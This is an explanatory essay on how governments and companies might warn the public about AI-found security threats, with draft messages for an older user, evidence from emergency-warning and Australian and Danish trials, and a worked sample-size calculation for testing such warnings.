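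Two days later, on a separate matter, the NSA (2026), the American agency that makes and breaks codes, announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat", and told the operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum encryption at once. On the same day, the NSA and two other government offices said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Eight technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, backed the faster move.

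None of these statements named the encryption concerned. General readers saw headlines such as Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described an "information vacuum" that filled with rumours, including one that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The earlier paper on post-quantum encryption added to the confusion because many people mistook the two discoveries for one. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. By Saturday, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, a US official was telling reporters, "Bank accounts are not being drained," a kind of specific denial that tends to make people wonder who had claimed otherwise.

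That day Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, that the new post-quantum standards did not share them, and that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. The statement included no hash and no outside test. But two competitors had found such weaknesses independently, and the government's own codebreakers took them seriously, which is considerable evidence.

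Meanwhile, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked the companies to pause the research, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. By his account, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the results. The NSA then denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

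*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published on 4 December, had already answered the case for a pause. Goldwasser, now a professor at MIT, welcomed careful disclosure but wanted to keep it separate from slowing discovery. She argued that encryption earns trust by surviving attempts to break it, and that a pause in a few American laboratories wouldn't stop anyone else from finding the same weaknesses. The article states that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument because a third could presumably do so too. Her argument is weaker against theft, since an adversary could get a result sooner by stealing it than by discovering it.

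The wife had savings in a bank. By the end of that week she had read that there was no immediate threat, so she knew she needn't move her money that day. She couldn't tell from "immediate" whether the danger was a year away or twenty, and the government's version used the word "widespread", which didn't rule out an attack on a few people. She also didn't know whether the weakness affected her bank, or whether it could one day break the encryption or only make it slightly weaker.

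A better clue comes further down in the joint statement, where both companies say they now mean to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, with the most important systems earlier. They had planned to do this over several years. Firms rarely hurry such expensive work for a remote danger, so a reader who noticed the change would conclude that the companies think the old encryption could become unsafe fairly soon, and that they have a plan for it.

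The NSA also warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. That matters more for her medical records, which she can't change, than for her bank password, which she can. She can't fix the encryption that protects either one, because banks, hospitals and software makers have to replace it. Her part of the change will mostly arrive as ordinary updates. Telling her this would have taken two sentences, and a third could have said that anyone who rings to move her savings because "the encryption has been broken" is a thief. Only her bank can tell her whether it is affected and when it will have finished changing over.

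## A worked announcement, and how to test it

Suppose Joan, who is 72 and lives alone, hears on the radio that a company called Acme AI has built a model that can break into computers and has decided not to release it. She has an iPhone with an update waiting and an old Windows 10 laptop that has had no security fixes since October 2025 because she never enrolled it for extended updates. The radio item lasts 40 seconds and ends without telling her what to do. Emergency managers, who warn people about floods and chemical spills, have decades of research on what to say in so short a time.

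### Five things a warning needs

In 1990 the American researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen described how people respond to emergency warnings. People have to hear a warning, understand it, believe it and see that it applies to them before they decide what to do and do it, and they can stop at any stage. Many lose time looking for confirmation first, perhaps by ringing a relative. Officials can shorten that search by saying who is sending the warning, what the hazard is and what it could do, who is in danger, what to do, and by when.

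*The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) recommends that order for short messages because people understood messages in that order better, believed them more and found it easier to decide. The sociologist Jeannette Sutton told the US Congress in December 2025 that only 8.5% of the emergency alerts sent to American phones between 2012 and 2022 were complete, with all five parts (Sutton, 2025, *Effective Alerts and Warnings*).

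For a software flaw, "who is in danger" means which devices are at risk, because the risk doesn't depend on where someone lives. Apple came close to a complete warning in March 2026, when it sent lock-screen notices to iPhones running old software. According to MacRumors' *Apple Now Sending Critical Security Alerts to iPhones Running iOS 17* (2026), Apple said it knew of attacks on out-of-date software, "including the version on your iPhone", and urged owners to install a critical update. The notice lacked only a deadline. Apple had already released fixes on 11 March for phones too old to run its newest system, according to its *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks*.

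OpenAI's open letter of 27 August did much worse because it didn't tell Joan whether her own devices were in danger or what to do, though it did give a source, a hazard and a rough time.

The emergency research fits her case imperfectly because it mostly concerns dangers that arrive within minutes or hours, and because researchers have usually measured what people think of a message rather than what they do after reading it. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026) removed one element at a time from warnings about a wildfire and a chemical release. The effect of each omission depended on the hazard, so nobody can say which of the five elements matters most in a warning about a software flaw.

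### What public health agencies add

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, teaches its staff six principles for emergencies: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect (CDC's *CERC*, 2018). Being first can conflict with being right. People often go on preferring the first source they hear, so a government agency has a reason to speak on the day of a company's announcement, even though it won't yet have checked the company's claims. The CDC advises saying what is known, what isn't and what is being done to find out.

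Its checklist, *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication*, adds two points to the five elements. Officials should not over-reassure people or tell them they shouldn't be afraid. They should also offer a minimum, a recommended and a maximum action, to match different levels of worry. For Joan, the minimum would be to install the waiting updates, the recommended action to turn on automatic updating as well, and the maximum to replace any device that can no longer get fixes. Three options are too many for a radio item, but they would fit on a leaflet. The checklist is professional advice and cites no trials.

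### Four drafts

Each of the four views of public warnings would lead to a different message. A company that believes in warning people openly and early might write:

> Acme AI has built a model that can find hidden flaws in almost any phone or computer and break in through them. We are not releasing it. We are using it to help software makers repair flaws first. We expect others to build similar models within a year. Criminals could use them against hospitals, banks and water companies. We don't know how likely that is. We will report again on 1 March, even if nothing has changed.

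This is honest about the uncertainty, and journalists can hold Acme to the promised date, but Joan still goes to bed without installing the update on her phone.

Someone who wants an action in every warning would spend most of the words on it:

> We at Acme AI have a new model that can break into phones and computers that lack the latest updates, and criminals may soon have models like it. Tonight, open Settings on each of your phones and computers and find Software Update or Windows Update. Install anything waiting, then turn on automatic updates. Allow about ten minutes. Each update closes gaps a criminal could use. If you get stuck, ask someone to help you in person.

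The message has all five elements, but the source is the weak one, because Joan has never heard of Acme and may mistake the message for an advertisement or a scam.

Supporters of protection by default would rather not address the public at all. They would have Microsoft put a notice on the laptops that need it:

> This laptop stopped receiving security updates in October 2025. We will turn them back on tonight, free, unless you say no. Leave it plugged in and switched on. To check this notice, or to say no, close it and open Settings, then Windows Update.

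Microsoft doesn't do this, since owners have to enrol themselves. If it did, Joan could ignore the notice and her laptop would still be protected, as long as she left it on.

A sceptic would want the message to come from someone with nothing to sell:

> This is a notice from the national cyber agency. Acme AI says its new model can break into most computers. Acme profits when people believe that. We have not yet tested the model, but we will publish our results by 1 February. Whether or not Acme is right, keep installing your updates.

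That is fair to everyone except people like Joan, who usually press "remind me later" and could easily take the last sentence as approval.

### A combined message

The best parts of the four drafts fit into 80 words:

> This is a message from the national cyber agency, Apple and Microsoft. Acme AI has a model that can break into phones and computers, and criminals may have one within months. Devices without the latest updates are at risk, perhaps including yours. Before bed tonight, open Settings, find Software Update or Windows Update, and follow the instructions. Updating closes the security gaps we know about and usually takes ten minutes. Turn on automatic updates while you're there. Nobody genuine will phone you about this.

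The announcement names its sources first, as the warning research recommends. It has three because people find a warning more believable when several different bodies give it. Acme isn't one of them because few Americans trust AI companies and people tend to judge computer advice by who gives it.

The second sentence describes the hazard and corrects the idea that a withheld model is harmless. It is no more frightening than it needs to be, because the most alarming messages in fear research worked no better than moderate ones. FEMA, the US emergency agency, advises giving the likelihood of an uncertain event in simple terms. "May" is the weakest word in the draft, and the agency making the announcement should replace it with a number if it has an estimate. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, cite evidence that people who are less comfortable with numbers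 understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%".

The announcement includes "perhaps including yours" because, in those studies, warnings reliably changed behaviour only if they covered the reader's own risk. Someone whose phone updated last night can also work out that the warning is mainly for other people.

The instruction comes next, with a deadline, so that frightened readers immediately see what to do, as Witte's theory requires. Sending people to their settings also keeps them away from fake pop-ups. Joan would find the offer to enrol for extended updates on her laptop's Windows Update page.

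With "That closes the gaps we know about", the agency tells her that the action works but doesn't promise that she will be safe. The draft also says the job takes ten minutes. Updates often take longer than people expect, so someone should time the job on a nine-year-old laptop before the agency prints that figure.

Frightening messages are best at prompting one-off actions. Turning on automatic updates is one, and it spares Joan most later warnings. The last sentence is there because fraudsters will read the announcement too.

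Research on ageing suggests that older people may pay more attention if good news comes first, which would mean putting "updates close the gaps" before the danger. The draft uses the order from the warning research because researchers have tested that order, though not on software updates. The agency will also need a longer page for people who want to know more. Bogucka and colleagues cite a test in which non-experts found a short description of an AI model easier to understand than a long one but trusted it slightly less.

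The draft still needs to be tested on people. The CDC advises taking drafts to community groups before an emergency. Testing this one for a morning at a pensioners' lunch club would show whether "find Software Update" is enough for someone who has to tap "General" first.

### When there is nothing to do at home

Now suppose that Acme's model has found a weakness in the encryption that protects bank and medical records. Joan can't repair it, so the message needs a different shape:

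> This is a notice from the national cyber agency. Acme AI has found a weakness in some of the encryption that protects bank and medical records. We don't know of anyone using it to steal anything. You don't need to do anything. Banks and hospitals are replacing the encryption and expect to finish by June 2027. Leave your money where it is. Anyone who phones and asks you to move it is a thief. We will report again on 1 March.

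"You don't need to do anything" replaces the instruction, and the next sentence explains who does need to act. The agency can tell people they needn't act only if that is true. If officials don't yet know, they should say so. "We know of nobody" is deliberately weaker than "nobody is".

The CDC's checklist warns that people who hear about an emergency that doesn't yet require anything of them rehearse what they would do, and some do it too early. In a scare about banks, that means withdrawing savings, perhaps to keep at home as cash. The CDC recommends giving such people something else to do. "Leave your money where it is" does this and is also sound advice. Telling people to install updates would work less well, because it would suggest that Joan could fix the encryption herself.

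### Who sends what

No single organisation can do all of this well. Acme knows what its model can do, and Microsoft and Apple know which devices lack a fix, but none of them can sit down with Joan at home.

| Sender | Its part | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Brief the others before announcing; publish its evidence, what it has done and when it will report again | Its website and the press, with the agency's message at the top |
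| Government | Check the claim; issue the combined message, or the version with no household action | Television, radio and letters |
| Device maker | Supply the fix; warn only the devices that lack it | Lock screen and update settings |
| Bank | Repeat the warning about phone calls; question unusual payments | Its app, statements and branches |
| Community group | Help people carry out the instruction | Lunch clubs, libraries and home visits |

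Several of these channels already carry such advice. Traditional Bank's *Just Update Now* (2025) tells the US bank's customers not to click "remind me later". In Britain, Neighbourhood Alert's *Keeping your devices software up-to-date* compares putting off an update to leaving the front door unlocked, and Hinckley and Bosworth Borough Council's *Internet safety awareness* tells residents to always download the latest updates. In 2026 an agency could have sent these organisations a short paragraph to pass on, including a reason to act that week.

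Community groups matter most for people like Joan, who have nobody at home to ask. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) found that members of socially isolated groups are more likely to respond late to a warning, or not at all. Sutton (2025) advises emergency managers to use local, familiar and trusted sources, and a librarian fits that description better than a ministry does.

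More senders mean more chances to contradict one another, and mixed messages from several experts are the first pitfall on the CDC's list. The five senders should therefore agree on the sentence that gives the instruction and repeat it word for word, though they can vary the rest.

A government shouldn't send this warning as an emergency alert to every phone in the country. American guidelines originally reserved these alerts for severe threats that call for action within about an hour. They now allow some less urgent messages, so an update warning might qualify. But Sutton told Congress that poor or irrelevant alerts may lead people to switch alerts off, and someone who did that over a Windows update might miss a wildfire warning.

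### Has any government tried this?

No government seems to have published a trial in 2025 or 2026 that sent people a security warning and then counted the updates they installed. The closest trials are from the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government (BETA), which ran them in 2019 and 2020. Their results depended heavily on what the researchers counted.

BETA's *Technical appendix* (2021) describes a trial that sent 60,508 subscribers to a government alert service one of six versions of an email about online threats, chosen at random. About 43% of those sent the plain version opened it, and 2.9% clicked a link. Adding a small "act quickly" icon raised clicks to 3.6%, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. A banner asking readers to pass the email on nearly tripled sharing, from 0.29% to 0.85%. BETA didn't record whether recipients updated anything.

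Clicks would be an especially bad measure of the combined message, which sends people to their settings and gives them no link. Counting clicks would treat a reader who did exactly as the agency asked as a failure, and one who only clicked on a link and skimmed a page as a success.

In another trial, 4,489 Australians read advice about installing updates promptly. The advice came from an expert, from someone like themselves, or with no messenger. Those who heard from the expert said they were slightly more likely to update at once (2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.59 with no messenger). Three weeks later, BETA asked the 73% who were still taking part how quickly they had installed their last update. The expert's group scored 1.53 and the group with no messenger 1.56, so the small gain in intentions did not lead to faster reported updating.

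Testing what people knew was no better a guide. When BETA asked whether it matters how soon people install an update, 48% of the expert's group chose the right answer at the follow-up, compared with 52% of those who had seen no messenger. Even if Joan remembers that delay is risky, she may be too busy to install the update. BETA's summary, *password123*, concluded that advice alone isn't enough to change behaviour.

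Even the follow-up measured only what people said they had done, and BETA's scoring made it less reliable. BETA's *Pre-analysis plan* (2020) gave a score of zero to people who had received no update notice in the past two weeks, the same as people who had ignored one. Someone whose phone updates itself overnight may never see a notice, and would then have received the lowest score.

*The Warning Lexicon* gives three further reasons to distrust stated intentions. An imaginary emergency lacks the cues people use in a real one, such as what the neighbours are doing. When nothing is at stake, people overestimate how readily they would act. And a questionnaire can't reproduce the obstacles people would face in a real emergency, which for Joan would include a full phone.

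Health researchers in Denmark did better by randomly assigning government letters about flu vaccination among more than 960,000 people aged 65 and over, then counting who was actually vaccinated. The gain was 0.89 percentage points (MDedge, 2023), which is small but worth the price of a letter. In a later trial of 881,373 people, described in EMJ's *Can Digital Interventions Improve Influenza Vaccination Rates?*, they assigned whole households so that a husband and wife would not get different letters and compare them.

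Australia has also used this method for a simpler task. *Behavioral Strategies for Local Government*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial in which officials in the Australian Capital Territory sent drivers different letters asking them to update their contact details, then counted the updates in the government's own records.

### Designing the trial

A device maker could run a similar test with updates. When it releases its next routine security update, it would randomly split the devices that haven't installed it into two groups, one getting the usual notice and the other the combined message. Nobody would be less protected than they are now. Seven days later, the company would count how many devices in each group were running the fixed software, including devices whose owners never looked at the screen. A third group could get the combined message without the sentence about Acme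 and the criminals.

Testing letters takes more cooperation, because a ministry can't see whether a laptop is up to date. It could ask volunteers to let researchers check their devices, but people who agree probably update more than most. A better plan is to choose at random which postal districts get the letter and have Microsoft and Apple report the share of devices updated in each district, without identifying anyone.

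How many people this takes depends on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. Suppose that half of the devices would normally have the update within seven days, and that a rise to 55% would make the message worth sending. The usual formula for the number in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.8416 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50, p₂ is 0.55 and p̄ is their average, 0.525. The 1.96 means that if the message did nothing, only one trial in 20 would appear to show a difference in either direction. The 0.8416 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that four trials in five would detect a real rise to 55%. The two terms in the square brackets are 1.384 and 0.594, which add up to 1.978. Squaring that gives 3.912, and dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives about 1,565 people in each group.

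That number is sensitive to the assumed starting rate. In an Australian government survey, four in five people over 65 said they regularly installed updates (Narromine News). If the seven-day figure were also 80%, detecting a rise to 85% would take only about 906 people per group. People tend to overstate good habits in surveys, so 50% is the safer assumption.

The size of the effect matters far more. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. If the message worked only as well as the Danish letters and raised the share from 50% to 50.89%, the trial would need about 49,500 people in each group. A trial of 1,565 would very probably miss such an effect, and officials might wrongly conclude that the message was useless. Microsoft could quickly enroll 50,000 laptops in a trial, but a charity sending letters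 could not.

Assigning whole households also raises the required sample size, since people who live together tend to behave alike. The standard adjustment multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each household and ρ is how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1. With two people per household and ρ = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.5, and 1,565 becomes about 2,348. The multiplier could be much larger for postal districts, which each contain thousands of devices.

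### Counting the harm as well

A message that gets more updates installed could still do harm that the device records wouldn't show. Researchers would need to survey a random sample from each group about a week later, and should expect to lose some of it, as BETA lost 27%. At that rate, they would have to approach about 2,144 people per group to get 1,565 answers from each.

Researchers should ask how worried people are about their devices, and whether the worry has kept them from banking or reading the news. The average alone can hide harm to the most anxious people, who may be numerous. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 American adults by their answers to a Pew survey and put 29.1% in a group they called "Extreme Alarm". Researchers should therefore ask a few questions about AI beforehand and report the results for the most alarmed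 separately.

The opposite harm is false reassurance. Joan may install the update and conclude that she is safe from criminals, including a scammer who phones the next day. The agency can check for this by asking, "If your phone is fully up to date, could a caller pretending to be your bank still steal your money?" If a smaller share of people answer yes in the group that got the message than in the group that didn't, the agency needs to rewrite the message's last sentence.

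Scam reports are harder to use. Only about one in 400 Americans aged 60 and over complained to the FBI about internet crime in 2025. At that rate, about four of 1,565 people would complain in a year, too few to show whether a message about updates has helped fraudsters. Showing that would take a trial with hundreds of thousands of people. Reports may also rise because people who have just heard a warning about phone calls report more of the calls they already get. Researchers should count the money lost as well as the reports, and ask whether any caller mentioned the update.

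Microsoft releases security updates on the second Tuesday of every month, so if a message fails, the agency could change one sentence and try again with the next release.
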